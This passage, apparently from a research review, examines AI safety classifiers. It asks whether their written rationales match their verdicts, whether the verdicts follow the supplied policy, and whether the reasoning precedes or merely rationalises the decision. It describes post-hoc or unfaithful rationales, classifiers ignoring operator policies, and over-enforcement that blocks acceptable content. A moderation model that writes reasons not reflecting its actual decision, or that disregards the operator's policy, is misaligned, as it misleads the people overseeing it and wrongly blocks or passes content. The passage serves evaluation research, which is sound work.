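One of the study's examples also suggests a weakness in the measure. A meme shows a man with a bottle of bleach and the captions "Sir...it's time for your medicine" and "I hear it kills the virus". Thyme mistook the bleach for cough drops and called the meme harmless. The newly trained model correctly called it harmful, but its rationale referred to the bleach only as "a product". A rationale can therefore score well by making fewer specific claims, which leaves a moderator with less to check. The training reward used the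 same checking procedure as the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that procedure accepts. Because the prompt gave a general definition of harm instead of numbered rules, the study shows whether rationales fit the image, but not whether they apply a platform's policy correctly.

### Verdicts that contradict their reasons

In some entailment failures, the verdict plainly contradicts the rationale. Li, Zeng and colleagues describe two examples from an earlier classifier, RSafe. It wrote that a chatbot's reply about training a dog to be aggressive could cause harm, but labelled the reply safe. When a question asked the chatbot to defend the Nazis as morally right, RSafe assigned the question to a prohibited category of political misinformation but also labelled it safe.

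Li, Zeng and colleagues asked two computer science students to review the reasoning of GSPR, the team's classifier, which reasons about a policy before giving a label and a category. In 74 of 80 cases with a correct verdict, both students found the reasoning valid and based on the policy. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88 for their agreement, but its table of ratings gives about 0.65. The students approved nearly everything, so they would often have agreed by chance.

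Of the 80 incorrect verdicts, GSPR misinterpreted the policy in 20, flagged allowed content in 17, and invented facts in 4. The reasoning supported one label and the verdict gave the other in only 10. The remaining 29 fit none of these types. Comparing the rationale with the verdict would therefore have exposed about one error in eight. To find the others, a reviewer would have had to check the policy and the content.

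Automated checks can easily miss even contradictions between a rationale and its verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a classifier that argues for both a safe and an unsafe reading, deliberates between them, names a winner and then gives its label. The named winner matched the label in 99.5% of examples, but people who read the deliberation itself found that it agreed with the label in only about 85%. Automatically comparing the winner with the label would therefore miss most of the disagreements that people found.

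### ConsisGuard's consistency score

The most direct attempt to measure grounding and entailment together comes from Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, a paper from May 2026. They use a model as a judge. It scores how correctly the rationale applies the policy to the content (grounding) and how well the verdict follows from the rationale (entailment). The overall score is a weighted sum:

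consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the paper does not state its value. Suppose it is 0.5 and both scores run from 1 to 10. The rationale for removing the bus post might get 2 for grounding, because it misdescribes the post, but 10 for entailment. Its consistency score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Another rationale might explain correctly that a post breaks rule 4, but the classifier labels the post safe. With 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, it also gets 6. An operator who sees only the total can't tell which problem to fix. If λ were 0.7, the two consistency scores would be 4.4 and 7.6.

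Wang, Chu and colleagues call a mismatch between rationale and verdict a "deliberation-to-enforcement gap" and divide it into two types. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", so harmful content gets through. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports a benign reading but the verdict is "unsafe", so the system blocks acceptable content. They count an output as a gap when its entailment score falls below a threshold chosen on validation data.

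Under the entailment instructions, the judge should give 1 to 3 points for severe contradictions and 10 for a rationale that fully supports the verdict. The judge should also deduct points if the rationale overlooks context, for instance by treating sensitive words in educational material as harmful. A rationale that misreads the content in this way may still support its verdict, so the entailment score partly measures whether the rationale is right about the content.

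### Training a classifier to be consistent

The researchers used these scores to train a classifier, also called ConsisGuard. Most moderation datasets contain content and labels but no reasons, so the researchers gave a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the content, the correct label and a policy with 25 risk categories, and had it write a rationale leading to that label. Some rationales cited irrelevant rules or failed to justify the verdict. The researchers discarded any rationale that scored below a consistency threshold and trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the rest.

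Training on good examples might still teach a model to write plausible rationales while it settles the verdict by some other route. The researchers therefore added a second stage that works on attention heads, the components with which a language model draws information from earlier parts of the text. They used causal tracing, a technique for finding which internal components affect an output, to pick out one set of heads that matters for writing the rationale and another that matters for the verdict. For each set they added up the heads' average activations, which gives two vectors, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict. They computed the same vectors from highly consistent examples as a reference, marked here with an asterisk, and penalised the model for departing from it:

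penalty = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms keep each vector near its reference. The last term, weighted by η, penalizes changes in the difference between the two vectors. It stays at zero if both drift by the same amount in the same direction, but grows if one moves without the other. A further penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those it gave after the first stage.

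The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard averaged an F1 of 81.58 on five sets of user prompts, compared with 80.82 for GuardReasoner 8B, an earlier classifier that also writes out its reasoning. On chatbot replies, the scores were 81.65 and 81.22. Both leads are small and may depend on the underlying model. With Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen, the same method scored 80.59 on prompts, slightly below GuardReasoner, which is also built on a Llama model.

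Consistency on prompts rose from 8.02 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to 9.39. Under-enforcement and over-enforcement both became rarer with the filtered rationales, and rarer still with the attention-head stage. The paper shows these rates in a chart but gives no figures for them in the text.

### What a higher consistency score means

The versions of ConsisGuard with one stage removed show that consistency and accuracy can come apart. These are the results on user prompts:

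| Version | F1, 3B model | Consistency, 3B | F1, 7B model | Consistency, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.87 | 7.45 | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Without DeepSeek's rationales | 74.09 | 8.53 | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Without attention-head alignment | 80.59 | 8.20 | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 80.96 | 8.86 | 81.58 | 9.39 |

For the smaller model, leaving out DeepSeek's rationales lowered F1 by almost 7 points compared with the full system. Despite its clearly worse verdicts, this version was more consistent than the one that kept DeepSeek's rationales and left out the alignment, meaning that its rationales fitted its verdicts better. This is possible because a classifier can misjudge a post and then explain the misjudgment coherently.

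Preference training has a similar effect. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of outputs to favour the better one. When DPO replaced the attention-head stage, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a consistency of 9.65, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard, but its F1 was lower, at 80.69. An operator who chose between them by consistency would get the less accurate classifier. Wang, Chu and colleagues argue that preference training improves consistency on the surface but does less for the internal link between reasoning and verdict. However, they measure that link by the distance between attention-head vectors, which their own method trains the model to reduce, so their method would be expected to do better on that measure.

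The scores are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model has a consistency of 8.02 in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, although its F1 is 69.94 in both. The 0.37 difference is larger than the 0.28 that attention-head alignment adds in the table above. The same judging procedure both selects the training rationales and grades the finished classifier, so ConsisGuard was trained on examples that the judge had already rated well. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be biased, and say that more human validation and additional judges would strengthen the results.

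What the rationales are grounded in is also unclear. According to the paper, ConsisGuard receives the policy with each judgment, but the printed prompt for this step includes an instruction to follow the risk categories strictly without listing them. If that is the whole prompt, ConsisGuard relies on what it learned about the categories in training, and an operator couldn't change its rules by editing the policy text.

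The filtering results are probably the most useful for someone building a classifier. When the researchers selected training rationales without the grounding score, F1 on prompts fell from 81.58 to 79.90, but without the entailment score it fell only to 80.88. Getting the policy and the content right seems to matter more than avoiding contradictions, as with GSPR's errors.

### Consistent rationales written after the fact

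A rationale can score 10 on both measures and still be post-hoc. The judge is given the policy, the content, the rationale and the verdict, but not how the classifier produced the rationale or the verdict. A classifier that reasons its way to a verdict gets the same scores as one that picks the verdict first and then writes the same rationale.

DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct label before it wrote each of ConsisGuard's training rationales, so every rationale was composed to fit a given verdict. Many are presumably sound, but as with Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, learning to write them need not change how a smaller model reaches its verdicts. Even if that model writes its rationale before the label, the verdict may not depend on the rationale, since *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a reasoning classifier's verdict can be fixed before its written reasoning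 begins.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a classifier that reasons in its internal states and reconstructs that reasoning in words only on request. In a human check of 100 examples, the reconstructed deliberation agreed with the final label 85% of the time. The earlier dual-hypothesis classifier, which writes its deliberation before every label, had about the same rate. The two tests used different data, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but agreement with the label doesn't show whether the text was written before or after the decision.

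## Whether the verdict depends on the policy

A rationale can fit both the rule and the verdict even if the policy had no influence on the outcome. An operator can test for that influence by rerunning the classifier on the same content with a different policy. If the classifier labels a post unsafe under every policy, including one that allows it, the cited rule doesn't explain the verdict.

A test of policy dependence needs both edits that change the policy's meaning and edits that change only its wording, because results on either kind mean little alone. A classifier that ignores the policy scores perfectly on rewordings, and one that reacts to every edit may score well when the meaning changes.

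The test is most informative when the policy contradicts what the model has learned. Language models learn in training that calling refugees vermin is hateful, and the forum's rule 4 also classifies it as hateful. A model could reach the right verdict from its training alone and then cite rule 4 correctly. Even if the model did use the rule, deleting it could leave the verdict unchanged, because the training is enough to produce the same verdict.

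### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on 13 models in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Ten were general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were specialised safety classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The material was in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. For most of it, human annotators had recorded the category of harm and its severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under a new policy without relabelling anything.

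Their base policy has five categories, such as self-harm and misinformation, and counts a request as unsafe only if its severity is high. A remark that women have historically faced discrimination touches on hate, but it is neutral information and therefore safe. The researchers define steerability as the share of verdicts that change when the policy changes:

steerability = items with a different verdict under the new policy ÷ all items

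They compare this figure with the share of verdicts that should have changed according to the human labels.

Removing the policy, which left no definition of safety in the prompt, changed average accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Alloula and colleagues think the base policy resembles the definitions the models learned in training, which is plausible because the large AI companies' policies have much in common. An accuracy test with a conventional policy therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the policy from one that doesn't.

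The researchers then tested two altered versions of the policy. One made every mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, so that even asking where to find resources on self-harm broke the rules. On 779 requests in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, though they should have changed over 15%. Some of that 5% may be noise, since a model can give different verdicts on identical runs and the steerability formula doesn't correct for this.

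The formula also doesn't check whether the right verdicts changed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter measure for image classifiers. It pairs two policies that require opposite labels for the same image, and credits a model only if it labels the image correctly under both.

### Class 1, class 2 and ball sports

A model might fail to follow an altered policy because it can't understand the instructions. To check this, Alloula and colleagues removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked the models to sort the same requests into class 1 and class 2, using the same categories of content. Steerability more than doubled. This suggests that the models understood the altered definitions better than their safety verdicts implied, and that they kept applying a meaning of "unsafe" learned in training even when the policy defined it differently.

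The new prompt also stated the class for each topic directly, whereas the safety prompt made the model decide on a severity first. This clearer layout may explain part of the gain, although accuracy under the base policy was about the same with either prompt.

More changes also didn't always mean better verdicts. The study reports balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, so guessing scores 50%. The class labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons under altered policies. With the policy that allowed self-harm and banned sexual content, they raised balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests from 57.5% to 68.1%. With the policy that banned any mention of the five categories, and with chatbot replies included, they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%.

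The ball-sports control used a deliberately absurd policy, under which any mention of a ball sport is unsafe and everything else is safe. On 240 made-up exchanges about sports and school subjects, most models scored above 95%, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. Two of the specialised classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron, did much worse.

The researchers also applied the ball-sports policy to the multilingual requests, some of which were seriously harmful. None mentioned a ball sport, so all counted as safe under this policy. Most models labelled them safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya mislabelled 15% to 45% of the harmful ones.

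This result suggests that training doesn't completely fix a model's verdicts. Most of the models applied a policy that was only about sport instead of their usual standards, but they struggled when a policy kept the familiar list of harms and changed a few entries. Perhaps a familiar list leads a model to apply the familiar definitions. The study doesn't test that explanation. If it is correct, it matters to operators, because they are much more likely to add an exception to a conventional policy than to write one that bans ball sports.

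Some models were consistently easier to steer than others. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least, and models that responded to one altered policy tended to respond to the other. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so an operator can't tell how steerable a model is from how often it agrees with human labels.

### Separating rewording from noise

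Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both halves of policy dependence. They had five models judge records of AI agents at work against a six-point policy, which forbids, for example, helping with fraud or sharing user data without authorisation. Four were cheap models of the kind operators use for high volumes, and the fifth was GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's larger flagship.

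The researchers reworded the policy in three ways that should not change any verdict. They changed the grammar, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. For instance, they rewrote "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" as a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorization, followed by a statement that sharing without it is a violation. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the default verdict in uncertain cases. If the annotators didn't agree, the researchers generated a new version.

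A verdict can flip for no reason at all, because these models sometimes disagree with themselves when given exactly the same prompt. The study therefore measures an excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = flips under a rewording − flips on identical reruns

For DeepSeek-V3.2, pairs of identical runs disagreed 5.0% of the time. Moving the exceptions flipped about 14.1% of verdicts, which is 9.1 percentage points more. Over 200 records, the 14.1% rate is about 28 flips, of which noise would account for 10 and the rewording for 18.

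| Model | Flips on identical reruns | Excess, grammar | Excess, synonyms | Excess, exceptions moved | All flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

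Correcting for noise changes the ranking. When the exceptions were moved, GPT-5.4-mini flipped more verdicts than Claude Haiku 4.5 (9.5% against 7.1%), but most of its flips were noise, while nearly all of Haiku's came from the rewording. GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more verdicts than noise would explain under any of the three rewordings.

The subtraction may overcorrect slightly. The study appears to compare each reworded run with the majority verdict of three identical runs, and a majority verdict varies less than a single run. If a model labels a record unsafe nine times out of ten, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. The true excess could therefore be a few points higher for the noisier models, including GPT-5.6-sol.

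For the other half of the test, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six points. The strict one uses phrases such as "must not" and "any", while the lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly". Switching from strict to lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 flips across the five models went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

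The smaller models tested by Weng and colleagues are sensitive to wording when they shouldn't be, but they respond far more to a change in strictness. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the model most affected by rewording, switching to a lenient policy had more than three times the effect of any rewording. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond about as strongly to rewordings as to real changes.

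The models may respond too much to strictness. ASSEBench, one of the two collections of records, has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. The switching test used 150 records on which these labels agree and 50 on which they differ. Going by these labels, about 25% of verdicts should have flipped. The four smaller models flipped 30% to 68% of the verdicts on the records where the labels agree. A flip in the right direction isn't necessarily correct, though some of these flips may be legitimate because the annotators worked from different instructions than the models.

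### The "unreasonable flips"

The study also reports that 18% to 43% of the smaller models' flips were "unreasonable", as were 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's. A flip is unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record (one where the two human labels agree) after a rewording that preserves the policy's meaning. These percentages aren't direct evidence that wording drives the verdicts because, unlike the excess flip rate, they don't subtract the flips that would have happened on an identical rerun.

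Even if a model's flips were pure noise, a large share of them would be unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear records under rewrites that preserved the meaning. The smaller comparison samples contained 100 clear and 50 ambiguous records from ASSEBench, and GPT-5.6-sol was tested with the same set-up. Each record had five rewrites, three that preserved the meaning and two that deliberately changed the emphasis. If noise were spread evenly, 100/150 × 3/5 = 40% of flips would be unreasonable. Noise is probably more common on ambiguous records, which would lower that figure. Even so, GPT-5.6-sol's 31% is no evidence that the wording affected it.

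The point matters because the figure decides the model's grade. Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish a Judge Card, a standard summary of how a model responds to changes in the policy. The card includes a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips)

For GPT-5.6-sol the first two terms are zero, so the score is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, which the card labels "Fragile". The whole deduction comes from the unreasonable share, which noise could produce. If a model flipped only once under the five rewrites, and that flip was on a clear record after an equivalent rewording, its unreasonable share would be 100% and its score would be zero.

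The excess flip rate on clear records alone is better evidence because it subtracts the noise. It was between 2.7 and 3.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 6.5 for Gemini 3 Flash when the researchers left out unreadable replies. The smaller models are therefore sensitive to wording even in clear cases. GPT-5.6-sol has a different problem, since two identical runs disagree about one time in sixteen. An operator could reduce that by taking the majority verdict from several runs.

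The rest of the Judge Card is more useful than its score. It records the separate measurements, the model version, the date, the number of reruns and the policy. The policy is included because results don't carry over well from one policy to another. In a repeat of the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest pooled excess flip rate of the four cheaper models (1.1 points) to the largest (6.1), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6 to 0.5.

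### Changing a threshold and reversing a rule

In one study, models changed a third as many verdicts as they should have, and in the other they changed more than the human labels would justify. Much of this difference is probably due to how each study edited the policy. Under the strict policy in Weng and colleagues' test, the model should choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it should lean towards "safe". A model can follow either instruction without reading any individual rule differently. Alloula and colleagues instead reversed what counts as harmful, so that a model had to call a request about suicide methods safe.

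The content also differs. Training strongly shapes how models judge suicide and sexual material, but probably has less influence on how they judge whether an agent should have confirmed an action with its user. The two studies had no models in common, either. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running both kinds of edit on the same models and content.

The effect of removing a policy also depends on the type of policy. *LPG* reports that removing all the rules lowered small models' accuracy by 12 to 20 points, whereas Alloula and colleagues found almost no change. *LPG*'s rules were specific to particular uses, and without them the models called nearly everything safe. The models couldn't have guessed these rules from their training, though they could have guessed a general ban on hate or self-harm. The same model may therefore depend on the policy when applying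 a company's unusual rules and hardly at all when applying its conventional ones.

### More policy detail on Bluesky

A more ordinary edit is to add detail. Majumdar and colleagues gave models versions of Bluesky's moderation policy that differed in detail. The basic version was 242 words of label definitions. Others added the community guidelines, which explain why Bluesky moderates, or detailed rules on scope and exceptions, or both. They call the guidelines the policy's "rationale", so in this study the word refers to instructions the model reads, not to anything it writes.

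On 1,000 randomly selected posts, 95% of gemma4's decisions on whether to flag a post were the same at every level of policy detail, as were 96% of qwen3.5's. Even a model that follows the policy should keep most of its verdicts, because most posts on a social network are harmless under any version of the policy, and the added text clarified the policy without reversing any part of it. Human annotators found only 2.7% of these posts unsafe, so a change in 4% or 5% of the decisions is large compared with the number of violations. Across the models, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

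Llama Guard 4 adapted less well. With its built-in categories, it flagged 11.5% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.14. When the researchers replaced those categories with Bluesky's policy, it flagged 7.5% and its F1 rose to 0.24, so the policy had an effect. But the general-purpose Llama 4 model, given the same policy, had an F1 of 0.44. *SingGuard* offers an explanation for such results: a classifier trained on fixed categories can learn to label content by how it looks, and may keep doing so even when the prompt contains a new policy.

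A classifier built to accept new policies may not apply them well either. Shieldstral, which Mistral trained for this purpose, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy and had an F1 of only 0.13.

### From the verdict to the citation

Neither of the two main studies scored rationales. Alloula and colleagues told the models not to explain their answers. Weng and colleagues asked for a short rationale with each verdict but scored only the verdicts.

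If a verdict stays the same after the relevant rule is reversed, the verdict didn't depend on that rule. Under the conventional policy, the same model would have had a suitable rule to cite for that verdict. A well-chosen citation under a conventional policy is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the policy, because a model relying on its training could produce the same citation.

In one case from Weng and colleagues, an agent had republished material from a public health website, and the human label was safe under both standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labelled it safe on all three runs with the original policy. It did the same after the change in grammar, with the rationale that the agent had only retrieved and paraphrased public information for educational purposes. When the exceptions were moved to the front, it labelled the case unsafe, with the rationale that the agent had shared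 copyrighted content in breach of the rule on private information. A reviewer might notice the grounding error, since a public web page isn't private information, but neither rationale shows that the order of the clauses had changed the verdict.

The percentages may not carry over to classifiers that write out their reasons before deciding, since the writing could make a model attend to the policy more closely. *LPG* gives some support for this. The researchers deleted only the rule that each unsafe conversation broke, then counted how often the verdict correctly changed to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, and a version that reasons in writing first did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so only 36% of the time.

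The reasoning version also kept the same verdict more often when the rules were shuffled, 89% of the time against 80% for the ordinary version. These rates are not corrected for how much verdicts vary between reruns. The deletion test is also fairly easy, because the correct answer is always "safe", which these models choose anyway when they have no rules.

Deleting a single rule is still the most informative test of a citation. Switching a policy from strict to lenient changes all six of its points at once, so the verdict might follow the policy's general tone even though the rationale cites one rule. If the operator deletes only the cited rule and the verdict stays at unsafe, either another rule also forbids the content or the verdict never depended on the cited rule. The operator can check whether another rule applies by reading the policy.

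Editing the policy may also change the verdict without changing the citation. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier for agents' actions that gives a safety verdict and a separate statement of whether the action complies with the policy. In one test, an agent asked to keep analytics data for 90 days, and the researchers cut the permitted period from 90 days to 30. The verdict correctly changed to unsafe, but the classifier still labeled the request compliant. In another test, the compliance statement was correct, but the verdict was unsafe both before and after the edit. An operator who checks only whether the verdict changes, or only the compliance statement, would miss one of these errors.

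## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

A verdict can depend on the policy without depending on the reasons the classifier writes down. The classifier might apply rule 4 correctly in its internal computation, then write a paragraph about rule 4 only because its training examples contained such paragraphs. To test whether the written reasoning affects the verdict, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the policy the same.

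Whether a classifier's written reasoning produces its verdict is a separate question from whether learning to reason makes the classifier more accurate. Two classifiers can be equally accurate even if only one relies on its written reasoning, and most of the published evidence is about accuracy.

### How classifiers learn to write reasons

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning and says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. But the reward, as OpenAI describes it, depends only on whether the judgment matches the experts'. Reasoning that helps the model find the right label should become more common, but irrelevant reasoning is not penalised as long as the label is right. *RSafe* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning, which is meant to help a classifier recognise new kinds of harm.

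The other common method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's text. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from four public moderation datasets that had labels but no reasons. They gave GPT-4o each user's prompt, the chatbot's reply and the correct labels, and asked it for step-by-step reasoning consistent with those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples, on which they trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

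Liu and colleagues then had the trained model answer each example several times, selected the examples it got right on only some tries, and trained it to prefer the outputs with the correct label. This stage treated reasoning as good whenever the correct label followed it. They say the reasoning makes the model more explainable, but acknowledge that they mainly tested whether people agreed with the model's prediction after reading the reasoning.

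Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, also gave their teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, the correct labels and told it not to mention them. They read 100 of its texts, found that explicit mentions of the labels were one of the common faults, and filtered out texts that contained them. The remaining examples read as if DeepSeek-R1 had worked out the label itself. Wang and colleagues also gave the correct labels to the teacher for ConsisGuard, the classifier they trained for consistency.

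Showing the teacher the answer keeps its own mistakes out of the training data, but it could also teach rationalising. Given the post about the man on the bus with the label "safe", the teacher writes that the user quotes the insult to condemn it. But if an annotator has wrongly labelled the post "unsafe", the teacher has to find a reason to remove it.

As with ConsisGuard, the smaller model can learn to write such texts without using them to reach its verdict. This may even be easier for a model that can recognise most harmful posts without written reasoning, but only tests on the finished classifier can show whether it happens.

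### The available tests

| Test | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Reads a provisional verdict from the model's internal activations before or during the reasoning | The model may not use the information the probe finds |
| Resampling | Has the model write new reasoning about the same content | The new text usually makes the same argument |
| Removal or shortening | Switches the reasoning off or limits its length | Accuracy can stay the same even if individual verdicts change |
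| Replacement | Inserts unrelated or opposing reasoning | Unnatural text may confuse the model |
| Reversed order | Compares reasons before the verdict with reasons after it | Usually requires two separately trained models |
| Separate training | Trains one model to reason and an identical one on labels alone | Measures whether reasoning is useful, not whether a verdict depends on it |

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the reversed-order test in *ThinkGuard*. They trained Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, on explanations from teacher models that had seen the correct labels. With 15,000 training examples, the version that gave the label first was right on 81.2% of BeaverTails, a public set of labelled conversations, compared with 78.1% for the version that explained first. The final ThinkGuard therefore gives its label first, so its explanation is post-hoc by design.

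Learning to write explanations may still have improved the labels. ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 across four test sets, compared with 72.3 for a version that Wen and colleagues trained only on labels. ThinkGuard writes each explanation after its verdict, so any benefit must come from training, where the model learns from the explanations which features of a conversation matter. The benefit was uneven, though, and the label-only version had a higher F1 on BeaverTails itself.

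### LeanGuard's controlled comparison

Liu and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from reasoning. Their 1-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 74.7 when trained on labels alone and 82.0 with the full GuardReasoner method. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.5 and 84.0. The label-only results look suspiciously weak, since the larger model scored about 7 points lower than the smaller one.

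In June 2026, Dongbin Na repeated the comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, using GuardReasoner's training data. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, optimiser and training schedule, and Na trained each three times. The 13 test sets, which include ToxicChat, BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, measure how well a model detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. The score is the average F1 across these three tasks.

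| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard (ModernBERT-large) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-1B, as released | 1.24 billion | 82.05 | – |
| GuardReasoner-3B, as released | 3 billion | 82.50 | – |

The Llama row is the most informative. Its difference of 0.07 points is well within the variation between training runs, so reasoning made no measurable difference to accuracy. Na's label-only model also came within 0.63 points of the released GuardReasoner of the same size, and scored almost 7 points higher than Liu and colleagues' label-only version. Most of the gain they reported at this size therefore probably came from a weak baseline. Reasoning made T5, an older type of model, clearly worse, but Na treats this as secondary evidence because T5 may be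 particularly prone to carrying early errors forward as it writes.

LeanGuard, Na's own classifier, can't write reasons. It reads up to 512 tokens in a single pass and outputs the labels directly, using about a hundredth of the computing power of a reasoning classifier. It outperforms GuardReasoner, but the comparison isn't controlled, because LeanGuard's base model is newer and of a different type. Na claims only that such a classifier is good enough.

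LeanGuard's advantage was larger when false alarms had to be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, it caught 44.8% of the harmful content, against 10.1% for the reasoning classifier. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning can raise overall accuracy but lower the share of harmful content caught at strict thresholds. Na also found that LeanGuard still scored 80.56 after he corrupted 30% of its training labels. He didn't test a reasoning classifier this way, so the result doesn't show which design is less affected by bad labels.

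### Reading the verdict before the model gives it

Equal accuracy doesn't show that a model's written reasoning has no effect on its verdict, so Na also examined the reasoning classifier's internal activations. He fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from these activations, at the point where the model gives its verdict, then applied it to an early and a middle point in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early point and the end. Na concludes that the model settles its verdict before it writes the reasoning.

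This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish the conclusion. The early point comes after the reasoning has begun, and a steady average can hide changes in individual cases. If the probe's confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.4 for one post and from 0.4 to 0.9 for another, both verdicts have reversed but the average is still 0.65. The probe may also detect a feature of the content, such as a mention of weapons, that stays in the activations whatever the model decides.

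Na also resampled the model's reasoning, and a majority vote over several samples changed the verdict for only 5.08% of inputs. Na infers that the reasoning seldom corrects a first impression, but resampling doesn't reveal the first impression. Suppose a model initially leans towards removing the bus post, but its reasoning applies the exception in rule 4 every time. Resampling would never change the verdict, even though the reasoning reversed the first impression in every sample.

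A month later, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a related classifier that also judges images. Two samples of reasoning about the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The length of the reasoning barely correlated with whether the verdict was right (−0.03). This is only weak evidence that the extra text is useless, because a model may write more about harder cases and also get more of those wrong.

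The same paper contains weak evidence that the verdict does depend on the written reasoning. Of GuardReasoner-VL's verdict scores, 99.8% were practically 0 or 1. A model would be this certain if it copied its label from a conclusion it had already written. The label would then depend on at least the last sentence of the reasoning, even if the model had favored that label from the start.

### Unfamiliar policies

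Sreedhar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning when the policy was unusual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts designed to trick chatbots. One version learned only the labels and others learned to reason first. Another learned to do both, so the researchers could switch its reasoning on or off.

The standard tests use conventional categories of harm. DynaGuardrail adds rules for particular applications, such as bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA describes settings in which the usual standards don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a film project that needs graphic descriptions. Its policies can contradict what the model learned in training.

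| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Standard tests, F1 | DynaGuardrail, F1 | CoSA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

On the standard tests, full reasoning added less than one point, and one sentence of reasoning did as well as the usual 15. On CoSA, full reasoning added more than six points, and most of that gain disappeared when the model could write only one sentence. The gain from full reasoning was largest for the game policy, where F1 rose from 0.720 to 0.865.

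The last two rows are the best evidence that reasoning affects verdicts, because they come from the same model. Switching its reasoning on made no difference on the standard tests but added 3.3 points on CoSA. Repeated runs on CoSA varied by about one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

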